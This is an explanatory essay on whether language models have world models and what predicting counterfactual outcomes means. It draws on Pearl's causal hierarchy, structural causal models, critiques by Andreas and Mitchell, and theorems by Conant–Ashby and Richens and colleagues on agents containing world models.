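# Whether language models have world models, and what it means to predict counterfactual outcomes

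## Language models and the meanings of "world model"

In psychology and artificial intelligence, a world model is, roughly, whatever lets a person or machine work out how some part of the world is arranged and what will happen in it next. Researchers disagree about whether language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have one. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it comes from the term itself, which some people use for an ability to predict and others for a structure inside the network that does the predicting. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, October 2026) still describes the term's meaning as "surprisingly ambiguous".

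### How a language model works

A language model estimates which token, a word or piece of a word, comes next in a text. The network turns each token of the text into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every list based on the text up to that token. The network then uses the last token's list to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, and most research on what a network represents consists of reading or changing them.

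In the first stage of training, developers train the network to predict each next token in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. If the network gave probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its penalty is −log *p*, and training adjusts the network to reduce this penalty. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is also the number of bits an ideal code based on the network's predictions would need to store that token, so predicting a text better is equivalent to compressing it better. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit to store, and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten.

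Developers then train the network further, first on examples of the behaviour they want and then with reinforcement learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained reinforcement learning in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). The network gets a problem and takes perhaps thousands of steps towards a solution. A grader scores the result, and the score becomes a training signal for every step. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) could still contrast language models with agents that learn by acting in an environment and seeing the consequences, but that contrast has weakened. Sutskever had heard that all the companies now have teams producing environments for this kind of training. Zhu suggests that training through interaction can strengthen whatever a model has picked up about the world from text.

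The systems of late 2026 do much more than continue a passage. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes models that reason through problems, write and run code, search the web and work with other agents. An ordinary program, the harness, calls the model repeatedly, runs the tools and keeps track of the task. This complicates the question of world models, because such a system might predict where a ball will land by writing and running a short physics program. In that case the program simulates the ball's motion, and the network's activations need not.

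### State and rule

Suppose a glass of water stands two centimetres from the edge of a kitchen table. The state is the set of facts that matter for what happens next: where the glass is, whether it is upright, how full it is, and what the floor below is made of. A photograph could record most of these facts, but it wouldn't show what would happen if a cat brushed against the glass. Predicting that also requires a rule that a glass falls when it goes over the edge and usually breaks if it falls from table height onto tile. Someone who knows the rule but not where the glass stands can't predict the outcome either.

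Reinforcement learning has a notation for the two parts. Zhu writes the state at time *t* as *s*ₜ and the agent's action as *a*ₜ. The rule, or transition function, gives the probabilities of the next state:

*s*ₜ₊₁ ~ *p*( · | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

In words, the next state is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the present state and the action. In Zhu's version, the distribution also depends on which environment the agent is in. The rule has to allow for chance because some dropped glasses don't break. Agents rarely see the whole state, so Zhu adds a second distribution for what the agent observes, given the state. For example, someone at the kitchen door may see the glass but not the crack in it.

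A language model's observations are sentences. In the talk *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) treats a story as a partial description of a world that changes state according to rules of physics and social life, not of language. A good way to guess the next sentence, and perhaps the only reliable way, is to infer the world's current state, predict what happens next and consider how someone would describe it.

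Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, illustrates the point with an old test passage. Janet wants to buy Jack a top, and Penny tells her not to because he already has one. In 2020, the language model GPT-3 continued the passage with Penny saying that Jack would get a top and Janet saying that she would get him one. It kept to the topic and gave the next line to the right speaker, but it lost track of the state of the story, in which Jack already owned a top. Later models handle this passage, as Andreas says, so the failure is now useful mainly as an example of losing track of a state.

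### From Craik to neural networks

The idea is older than the computer programs. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Craik (1943) proposed that thought predicts events in three steps: it translates an outside process into symbols, derives further symbols from them by reasoning, and translates the result back. He defined a model as any physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but adds together oscillations of different frequencies, whose sum follows the height of the water at a given place. An animal with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head could try out alternatives before acting. Craik offered this as a hypothesis, called the anatomical evidence scanty, and warned that any working model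 must break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates.

The tide predictor can predict, and anyone can open it and see the structure that produces its predictions. Early artificial intelligence also combined this ability with a visible structure. *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) describes how, in the late 1960s, the program SHRDLU answered questions about blocks on a tabletop using a model that its programmer had built by hand. Such models did not scale up to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them because he thought the world was its own best model.

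Reinforcement learning revived the idea in a learned form. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent plans with a component that predicts the next state from the current state and a possible action. The survey *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024) credits work from 2018 with popularizing "world model" as a name for neural networks that do this. Such a model is an explicit part of the system. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) observe in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that the designers decide where it sits and how it learns.

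With language models, the term also came to be used for representations that a network learns without anyone designing them. For example, researchers trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then found the position of the pieces in its activations. Li and colleagues compare such findings to the cells in a rat's brain that track where the animal is. Under their definition, a network need only represent the state of the world in some nontrivial way, and they leave the effects of actions to later work. *Beyond World Models* (2025) describes the prevailing conception as including the rules by which states change. A network whose activations recorded the position of the glass, but nothing about falling, would therefore have a world model only under the first definition.

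### Maps, orreries and simulators

In the talk and in a 2024 essay, *Language Models, World Models, and Human Model-Building*, Andreas treats being a model as a matter of degree. He judges a model by the questions it can answer and the work its user must do to get the answers. His examples are models of the solar system. The lowest grade in the table, a lookup table, comes from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's summary of his essay in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025).

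| Kind of model | What it contains | A question it can answer | A question beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Stored answers to a fixed list of questions | Any question on the list | Any other question |
| Map | A fixed picture of sizes or positions | How much farther from the Sun is Saturn than Mercury? | Where will the planets be in three weeks? |
| Orrery, a mechanical model with a crank | Parts that move as the planets move | When is the next eclipse? | What if Earth and Mars changed places? |
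| Simulator | Masses, positions and the law of gravity | What if Earth and Mars changed places? | In principle few about motion, though each costs more computing and more setting up |

The orrery can't show what would happen if planets were exchanged, because its maker built the orbits into the mechanism. To find out what would happen without Mars, someone would have to calculate new orbits and rebuild it. The simulator calculates the orbits from the forces each time it runs, so a change in the starting conditions affects everything else.

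In August 2024 Andreas placed language models somewhere between maps and orreries when they only generate text. He thought they moved towards simulators only when they had tools or room to write out intermediate steps. Mitchell similarly compared the way models keep track of who is doing what in a story to an orrery, and knew of little evidence for anything like a detailed causal simulator. Both judgments are dated in one respect, because tools and written-out reasoning, which Andreas treated as extras, are now part of ordinary use.

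Mitchell also raises a difficulty with the comparison to a map. A map is useful to someone who can read it, so if a network contains a map, some other part of the network has to read it. She regards the question of what reads the map as unsolved, for brains as well as machines.

### Sutskever's claim and Mitchell's doubts

The best-known statement that language models have world models comes from Sutskever. In March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, that a network which learns to predict the next word is learning a world model. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he argues that predicting text well means compressing it well, and that to compress a text really well, a network has to capture the process that produced it, which is people living in a world. He says that "this text is actually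 a projection of the world," and that the more accurately a network predicts the text, the more of the world it recovers.

Sutskever pointed to an earlier OpenAI network that was trained only to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. Researchers found that a single neuron in the network tracked whether a review was favourable. He also offered a thought experiment about a detective novel that breaks off on the last page, just before the culprit's name. He suggested that whoever can predict the name has understood the book.

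The neuron is evidence that prediction alone can produce a representation of something behind the text, though only of one fairly simple thing. The detective novel seems to me too extreme an example to be strong evidence, since it describes what reliable prediction would take, and a network might do fairly well by knowing how such novels usually end.

Millière and Buckner give a clearer version of the compression argument, which they take from Andreas. Someone who must continue the series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 is better off storing "prime numbers" than the list. But a network has to find the short description only if it lacks the capacity or the training to use a longer one.

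Mitchell's doubts start with networks that preceded language models, which often did well on a task for the wrong reasons. One that classified photographs of skin lesions had learned to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of cancer, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions more often included one. A rule like this, which works in a limited range of cases without representing why, is a heuristic. A very large network could hold enough heuristics to look as if it had a world model. Mitchell guesses that people form abstract models partly because their memory is too small to hold that many heuristics.

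She also collects definitions of "world model" and finds no agreed one. One definition is internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world. Another requires representations that keep as much of the world's causal structure as the agent's tasks need, and a third also requires them to be efficient to use. She concluded in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (February 2025) that there was not yet strong evidence that language models develop abstract world models. The evidence she cited for heuristics came largely from small networks with narrow tasks, so it suggests what large models might be doing more than it shows what they do. Other sceptics go further. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, holds that a system that learns from language alone will never come near human intelligence.

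Sutskever has since qualified his position. In the 2025 interview he still described the training text as the world projected by people onto text, but he also said that the models generalize "dramatically worse than people". Both statements can be true if a network learns some of the world's structure from text but misses other parts.

### Two senses and three questions

Much of this argument conflates two meanings of "world model". In the behavioural sense, a system has a world model if it can correctly predict what would happen under altered circumstances, however it produces the predictions. In the internal sense, it has one if a structure inside the network represents the state or workings of some part of the world, and the network uses that structure to produce its output. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* divides the research in nearly the same way, into work on internal representation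 and work on predicting the future.

A system can have a world model in one sense of the term but not in another. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table listing each possible sequence of moves beside the resulting board. The table is feasible because there are fewer than a million such sequences. The program would never make a mistake, yet they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. Conversely, a network's activations can contain a fact that the network never uses to produce its output.

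We can ask three questions about a language model and the glass on the table. Can the model predict what would happen if the cat pushed the glass, or if the floor were carpet? Does anything inside it represent the glass, the edge and the fall? Does that representation produce the prediction? The answer could be yes to the first two and no to the third if the model represented the glass's position accurately but answered "it would break" because those words often follow "glass" and "fell".

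## What it means to predict a counterfactual outcome

While a glass is still standing on a table, someone could ask whether it would break if it fell on carpet. After it has broken on tiles, they could ask whether that same glass would have survived on carpet. The second question is harder because a good answer has to account for what the pieces show about how the glass fell and how weak it was, and nobody can drop the same glass again to check.

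### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning*, sorts such questions into three levels, which he pairs with seeing, doing and imagining. A made-up medical case in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the answers can differ between levels. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Every resistant patient who takes a certain drug survives, and everyone else who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have.

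| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | The records show that a patient took the drug. How likely is she to have survived? | 74% (32% for patients who didn't take it) |
| Doing | How likely is a patient to survive if officials give the drug to everyone? | 25% (40% if they give it to no one) |
| Imagining | A patient didn't take the drug and died. How likely is it that she would have survived with it? | About 2% |

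The drug looks good in the records because doctors give it mainly to the people it helps. If officials gave it to everyone, three quarters of the patients would die. Nearly all the patients who died without it lacked resistance, so the drug wouldn't have saved them.

In Pearl's notation, the answer to the question about seeing is P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = 1), where *X* = 1 means taking the drug and *Y* = 1 means surviving. The answer to the question about doing is P(*Y* = 1 | do(*X* = 1)). According to Pearl, answering a question requires information from the same level or a higher one. Hospital records provide information at the level of seeing, and controlled experiments provide it at the level of doing. No experiment can provide it at the level of imagining, because researchers can't rerun a trial without the drug on the same people who took it.

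The behavioural sense of "world model" covers both doing and imagining. Pearl reserves "counterfactual" for questions about imagining, but people who study language models often use it for both.

### How a structural causal model gives an answer

A structural causal model, as Bareinboim and colleagues define it, has four parts: the variables it explains, background variables that it takes as given, a function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each function has the form

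*v* ← *f*(*pa*, *u*)

Here *pa* stands for the values of the variable's direct causes, called its parents, and *u* for the background factors that affect it. The arrow marks a one-way assignment. In the medical case, survival is a function of the drug, resistance and a background factor that amounts to luck. Changing the drug can change survival, but not the other way round.

Causal models represent an intervention on a variable by replacing its function with a constant and leaving everything else unchanged. Suppose someone rolls two dice and reports their sum and difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference is certainly 0. But if the person reports a sum of 2 regardless of what the dice show, the chance that the difference is 0 is still one in six.

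Imagining takes three steps. For the patient who went without the drug and died, they are:

1. Infer the background factors from what happened. Of all patients, 48.3% go without the drug and die, and only 1.05% do so despite being resistant. The chance that this patient was resistant is therefore 1.05/48.3, or about 2%.
2. Change the variable. Set the drug to "taken", and leave her resistance and luck as they were.
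3. Recompute. With the drug she survives only if she is resistant, so the answer is about 2%.

Someone who skipped the first step would use the general rate of resistance and get 25%, which is the answer to the question about doing.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

That calculation used the equations, which are usually unknown. A smaller example shows why data may not reveal them. Let *U* be 0 or 1, decided by a fair coin toss that nobody sees. A separate coin toss decides whether a patient takes a treatment. *X* is 1 if the patient takes it, and *Y* is 1 if the patient recovers. In model A, *Y* = *U*, so the treatment does nothing. In model B, *Y* = *X* xor *U*, which means that *Y* is 1 when *X* and *U* differ, so the treatment cures half the patients and harms the other half.

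| Hidden coin | A, untreated | A, treated | B, untreated | B, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *U* = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *U* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each column contains one 0 and one 1, so half the patients recover under either model, with or without the treatment. A randomised trial of any size would therefore give the same results under both. But the models differ about what would have happened to an individual patient. If a patient had the treatment and recovered (*X* = 1 and *Y* = 1), her coin must have been 1 under model A, and she would have recovered anyway. Under model B her coin must have been 0, and she would not have recovered without the treatment.

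The models differ only in how they pair treated and untreated outcomes within the same person, and a trial never shows both outcomes for one person. Researchers would need to know something about the mechanism to decide between the models, for example from a blood test that revealed *U*.

Similarly, observational data don't generally determine the effects of interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models that produce identical observational data, although treating everyone leaves the recovery rate at one half in one model and raises it to three quarters in the other. Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that for almost any structural causal model, there is another that matches it on all observational data but differs in the effects of interventions, and another that matches it on all interventions but differs in counterfactuals.

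The theorem assumes a finite set of observed variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops. It covers all structural causal models with those observed variables, assuming no other knowledge that would rule any of them out. "Almost" means that if someone drew a model at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero. One exception is a model in which *X* is a fair coin flip and *Y* copies it, where experiments settle every counterfactual.

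This may not hold for real mechanisms, because they aren't random draws from a smooth distribution, and some everyday ones, such as light switches, come close to the exceptional kind. An assumption can also make an answer possible by ruling out enough of the competing models. For example, if researchers know that sex is the only thing affecting both who takes a drug and who recovers, they can work out the drug's effect from records alone by comparing people of the same sex who did and didn't take it.

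Data can also narrow an answer without determining it exactly. If 90% of patients recover with a treatment and 10% recover without it, at least 80% (90% minus 10%) must recover only with it. In the coin example, the same subtraction gives a minimum of 0%, which rules nothing out.

### A boat in a hidden current

*Counterfactual World Models* (November 2026) proves a related result for learned world models, then looks for an assumption under which that result no longer applies. It uses joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict a numerical summary of the next image instead of the image itself. These aren't language models, but the proof doesn't depend on the type of network.

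In the paper's main illustration, a boat picks a heading while an unseen current pushes it. A network trained on many such trips learns where the boat ends up on average for each heading. The counterfactual question is where the boat would have gone on one of those trips if it had taken a different heading in the same current. The paper proves that records of what happened can't answer this by themselves, however many there are and however good the network is. Suppose the outcome of one action is a number *U*, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome of the other action might be *U* again, or it might be 1 − *U*. Both possibilities give the same even spread, but if the first action's outcome was 0.9, the other action's would have been 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other.

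A network that infers the hidden disturbance and reuses it has the same problem. Relabelling its internal noise separately for each action never changes its ordinary predictions but can change its counterfactual answers.

The added assumption is that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, as a propeller and a current do. Over a short time, switching the action then changes the outcome by nearly the same amount whatever the disturbance was. So

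counterfactual outcome ≈ observed outcome + (prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken)

Suppose the network predicted that the boat would end up 10 metres east, but it ended up 12 metres east. If the network predicts 3 metres east for the other heading, we add the same 2-metre difference to get the counterfactual answer, 5 metres east. Under the paper's conditions, the share of the disturbance's effect that this rule misses shrinks with the square of the time step.

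In the coin example, the rule gives 1 + ½ − ½ = 1, which is model A's answer. The assumption excludes model B, in which the effect of the treatment depends entirely on the hidden coin. If model B were true, the rule would be wrong about every patient, and no trial would reveal the error.

On four simulated systems, including a robot hand and a ball in a cup, the uncorrected networks accounted for 38–46% of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes. The correction raised this to 86–96% without retraining. A predictor with a perfect model of the simulator, but no information about what had happened in the particular event, reached only about 50%, so most of the gain must come from using the observed outcome. Reaching 90–94% on a simulated underwater vehicle took sixteen times as much data.

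The rule failed when the assumption didn't hold. When the disturbance scaled the command, as a worn motor does, the corrected predictions were worse than the uncorrected ones. The rule also failed for a pusher that might or might not touch a block. Its success therefore depends heavily on the assumption, which ordinary data can't confirm.

### Nearest worlds and possible interventions

Philosophers had already asked what should stay the same when we imagine a change. In the late 1960s and 1970s, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed an account in which "if the floor had been carpet, the glass would have survived" is true if the glass survives in the possible worlds with a carpet floor that are most like ours. Stalnaker assumed that one such world is always the most similar, while Lewis allowed ties. Lewis could therefore say of a coin that was never tossed that it might have landed either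 way, and that neither "it would have landed heads" nor "it would have landed tails" is true.

In Lewis's account, whether a counterfactual is true depends on which worlds count as most similar to ours. He later proposed, roughly, that the nearest world matches ours until shortly before the change. A small, local violation of the laws of nature then brings about the change, and events follow the laws again afterwards. This is close to replacing one function in a structural causal model and recomputing what follows. But Lewis started from similarity between worlds and hoped to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals, whereas Pearl derives counterfactuals from causal mechanisms. Pearl's version also gives probabilities and a procedure for calculating them when the equations are known.

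The philosopher James Woodward holds that a good explanation lets us answer "what if things had been different" questions. He ties these questions to interventions, which are changes to a variable that affect the outcome only through that variable. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring one, so the barometer reading doesn't explain the storm. Woodward's conditions for an intervention apply to changes in the world, unlike Pearl's do-operator, which is an operation on a model.

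Woodward's questions are mostly about doing, since many of them can be answered without inferring the hidden factors in a particular case. He also allows a relationship to hold under some changes and fail under others. For example, Andreas's orrery can be used to answer questions about other dates correctly, but not questions about exchanged planets. For language models, this suggests asking across how wide a range of changes their predictions remain correct.

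### What a text predictor has to go on

In 2018 Pearl thought the hierarchy explained why systems that learn only associations can't reason about new actions or explain causes. His justification assumed data such as a hospital's table of who took a drug and who survived. A language model in its first stage of training seems a clear example of such a system, since it learns which tokens tend to follow which. Unlike the hospital's table, though, its training text includes reports of drug trials, accident investigations and arguments about what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

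The philosopher Justin Tiehen argues in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test* that even if causal facts are unobservable, the words "cause" and "would have" are as visible in a text as the word "red". A system limited to associations can therefore learn which counterfactual statements tend to accompany a description of, say, a firing squad. He adds the rejoinder that such a system depends on people who can act and imagine, and who wrote down the results.

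Pearl has changed his mind about the restriction. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked him whether AI was still at the level of seeing, and Pearl answered that the limits no longer hold because "text may contain information on levels two and three." He had tried ChatGPT on his own example, in which a captain signals two riflemen, both fire, and either shot alone would kill the prisoner. He asked whether the prisoner would be alive if one rifleman had held his fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT answered that the other rifleman's shot would still have killed him, and Pearl gave it an A+. He still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model, and said that it would need prompting from scratch on a problem about inoculation with the same structure. The interview reports no test of that claim and concerns the ChatGPT of 2023.

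According to *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), the patterns in scientific writing follow real causal structure because the writers understood that structure. This is a reason to expect text to be informative, but only about what somebody has found out. If every document about the coin treatment were a trial report, someone who had read them all still couldn't tell model A from model B.

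### Causal parrots

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) accepts that text gets around the theorem, but argues that language models recite what they have read. People can learn that altitude affects temperature by taking measurements in many places and working out the relationship, or by reading it in Wikipedia. The paper regards the first way as closer to understanding, and argues that language models learn in the second way.

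Zečević and colleagues define a "meta" causal model, whose variables are facts about another causal model. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person, with a correlation of 0.79, probably because wealth affects both. Figures on chocolate and prizes alone can't show what would happen if a government handed out chocolate, but we can work that out from a sentence stating that wealth drives both. For a system that learns from text, that sentence is another observation. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the reason is that the fact was in its training data and giving it as the answer minimized the training error. They didn't prove this, and thought two of the three things a proof would require were probably infeasible.

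One paper tested models on causal chains of up to ten variables. Given statements such as "A causes B" and "B causes C", the models had to say whether A causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right, and two other models of its time got 50% and 20%. GPT-4 got everything right, but an earlier version of the paper was already online and may have been in its training data.

A smaller test that used the invented words Quab, Blaong and Wahrg seems more informative to me. Without worked examples, GPT-3 got none of the six questions right and GPT-4 got all six, though six questions are very few. GPT-4 is unlikely to have read whether a Quab causes a Wahrg. It might have learned from text the general rule that causes form chains, but if applying a general rule to new cases counts as parroting, it is hard to say what wouldn't.

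Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply with experiments in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained a network to imitate records of an expert working with five linked variables, whose links changed from one episode to the next. The expert first altered each variable in turn to see what it affected, then chose the alteration that would raise a target variable most. Variable D never influenced variable E in the training records, but it was a major influence in the test, where the network had to experiment for itself. The network found and used this link, and its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had worked best so far.

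Lampinen and colleagues also found that Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next token, could apply strategies for experimenting to new cases when its prompt contained a few examples with explanations. This is good evidence against the idea that a passively trained system can only repeat causal links it has already seen. But the network had to be able to intervene during the test, and in follow-up experiments observing alone was not enough. The result therefore applies better to a model that can run code or try things out than to one answering from memory.

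*Better Think Thrice* (2026) separates two steps in answering a counterfactual question: recognizing that it is about a modified world, and then reasoning correctly within that world. GPT-4's answers about Quabs suggest that it has some ability to reason within a modified world when the premises are explicit, though the questions involved only short chains of reasoning.

In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) says that Pearl's framework can't easily explain how language models learn causal structure. He argues that training on text resembles experimentation. Across many different contexts, the network learns which changes of wording affect what follows, much as an experimenter learns by varying one circumstance at a time. One difficulty with this comparison is that an experimenter decides what to vary, whereas people wrote the training texts for their own reasons. A word can affect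 which words come next without naming a cause of anything.

### Conditioning on a text and intervening on the world

The same difficulty arises with prompts. Suppose a language model has learned only from the records of the hospital described above, and a user types "The patient took the drug." If the model predicts the records accurately, the patient will survive in 74% of its continuations, because the sentence is evidence that a doctor saw high blood pressure and therefore that the patient is resistant. This prediction is right about the records, but officials who relied on it when planning to give everyone the drug would expect three times as many survivors as they would get.

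The user has conditioned on a piece of text, which means asking what usually goes with it. Intervening would mean changing who takes the drug while leaving everything else as it was. Typing the sentence intervenes on the model's input but changes nothing at the hospital. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) shows that the three levels take the same form when applied to how a language model generates text, at least if one conditions only on the variable at the start of the process. The paper stresses that observations and counterfactuals still mean different things. The result concerns what the model would have written, so it doesn't make the model's output a counterfactual about patients.

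Predicting a text that reports an event is also different from predicting the event itself. If a prompt begins like a news story from 2060 about the end of ageing, an accurate predictor would probably continue it as fiction, even if the user wanted a forecast, because most existing texts that begin this way are fiction. The prompt is evidence about what kind of document it belongs to and who wrote it, and it provides evidence about the world only through those facts.

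Users can narrow both gaps by describing the intervention in the prompt. After "Suppose officials gave the drug to every patient, whatever their symptoms", a typical writer would reason about an intervention, and a good predictor of such writing would have to do the same. Training models to follow instructions also encourages them to treat the sentence as a question. Conditioning on the right words can therefore produce a correct answer about an intervention if the model has learned enough about the drug or can work it out.

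### Scoring an answer when nobody saw the outcome

Researchers can check a counterfactual prediction in a simulator by running the simulator again. To score its predictions, *Counterfactual World Models* restarted each simulator from the same state, with the same hidden disturbance but a different action, and compared the result with the prediction. Outside a simulator, the closest substitute is to repeat a trial while the disturbance persists, such as by sending the boat out again while the current is still the same.

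A question can also state all the rules, as Pearl's firing squad example does. The answer then follows by deduction, so a grader can check it without observing anything. Many tests of language models work this way. They measure whether a model can reason from given premises, which is different from knowing how, for example, real riflemen behave.

Randomised trials can check counterfactual predictions about real people, but only on average. If a model predicts what would have happened to each patient without a treatment, the average of its predictions should match the average outcome in the untreated group. Models A and B would both pass this test, even though they disagree about every patient. Consistency checks also catch only some wrong answers. For example, if a model predicts that a patient would have died without the drug, and the drug is then put back into the scenario, the model should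 predict the outcome that actually occurred.

Some counterfactual questions have no simulator, agreed set of rules or second trial to check an answer against. One of Pearl's examples is whether Kennedy would be alive if Oswald hadn't shot him. Mackenzie recalls an earlier interview in which someone asked Pearl how you know whether you have the right causal model, and he answered, "By argument."

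## Proofs that competent agents must have learned a model

Craik's idea of a small-scale model in the head was a hypothesis. Since 1970, several researchers have tried to prove a similar claim, that anything that acts successfully enough in a world must have learned how that world works. Such a proof would matter for language models because behaviour is much easier to observe than the inside of a network. The oldest of these theorems proves far less than its title suggests. The recent ones prove considerably more, but only about idealized agents that partly resemble language models.

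### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper whose title is its conclusion, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps some outcome under control, as a thermostat controls the temperature of a room. The outcome, *Z*, depends on the state of the system, *S*, and the state of the regulator, *R*. In their proof, Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as good if it made *Z* as predictable as possible, which meant making its entropy as low as possible. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same.

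If a regulator is good in this sense, the system's state *S* determines the outcome *Z*. The regulator may still use different settings for the same *S*, but only if they all lead to the same outcome. A designer could therefore choose one of those settings for each *S* without changing the outcome. The resulting regulator's state is a fixed function of the system's state, which is all that "model" means in the theorem.

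In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, the philosopher Imran Thobani (2024) shows how little this requires with the example of a golf green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole, whatever the putter's angle. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is a good regulator, and its angle is a function of the hole's position because a constant is a function of any variable. But the putter doesn't model the hole. Thobani adds that the proof shows only that some good regulator has this form, not that every good regulator does. A regulator could also minimize entropy by producing the same bad outcome every time.

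*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection about constant functions and refers readers to a 2021 discussion by John Wentworth. Control theorists later proved a stronger version of the original theorem, the internal model principle, which requires different states of the environment to correspond to different states of the controller. Thobani replies with the counterexample of a bicycle's suspension spring, whose length mirrors the height of the ground under the wheel. He thinks a model must also make predictions that represent things in the target system and that an agent can use to guide its behaviour.

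In 2025, Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues published a repaired theorem showing that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. But the beliefs may be trivial, as they presumably would be for the putter, and they depend on the observer's interpretation.

A fixed angle is enough for the putter because it has only one task and the slope carries the ball to the hole. A fixed angle would fail if the player sometimes had to keep the ball out of the hole, or if someone levelled the green. The newer theorems are about agents that succeed at many tasks or under many conditions.

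### Adapting when the world changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, considered agents that keep performing well when parts of their world change. Suppose a hiker decides whether to take shelter by looking at a barometer. As long as the barometer works, the hiker doesn't need to know why low readings go with storms. If someone jams the needle and tells the hiker, the hiker must ignore the reading to keep choosing well. The hiker should still take shelter when the air pressure really falls. Over enough changes of this kind, the hiker's choices show which variables affect which others.

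Richens and Everitt proved that any agent whose failures stay within a limit across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The agent knows which change has occurred, and an observer can recover the model from what the agent would do under each one.

### Pursuing many goals in one world

Richens and colleagues keep the world fixed and vary the goals instead. Their world has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

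They define a world model as an approximation of the transition function whose error stays within some limit ε. Write *P* for the true probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and *P̂* for the estimate. The definition then requires

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ ε

for each state, action and next state. A representation of the present state alone, such as the position of the pieces in Othello, wouldn't meet this definition.

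A goal in this setting specifies states to reach or actions to take, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, and a larger goal can offer a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

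The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The theorem assumes that this limit holds for every goal up to depth *n* and that the agent doesn't choose its actions at random. It assumes nothing about how the agent was built or trained.

### How choices reveal a probability

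Suppose pulling a lever turns on a light with probability 0.3, and an observer wants to discover this number from an agent's choices alone. The observer gives the agent the goal of pressing button A or button B, then pulling the lever ten times with a particular result. The agent succeeds if it pressed A and the light comes on at most *k* times, or if it pressed B and the light comes on more than *k* times. The agent can't influence how often the light comes on in those ten pulls, so a perfect agent presses the button for the likelier result.

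| *k* | Chance of at most *k* lights | Chance of more than *k* lights | A perfect agent presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | B |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | B |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | A |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | A |

The agent switches at *k* = 3, so the observer estimates the probability as 3/10. This estimate matches the true probability exactly partly by luck, because any probability from about 0.26 to 0.35 would produce the same switch. More tries narrow this range. Each try adds two sub-goals (pulling the lever and getting the required result) and the button adds one more, so a goal with ten tries has depth 21.

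An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but its error is limited. With δ = 0.5, it can press the worse button only when its chance of success is at least half the better one's. In the table, the agent can therefore press either button at *k* = 2 and *k* = 3, but must press the better one at *k* = 1 and *k* = 4. So it must switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the observer's estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

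By repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state, the observer can recover the whole transition function. Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues limits the error of each estimate:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

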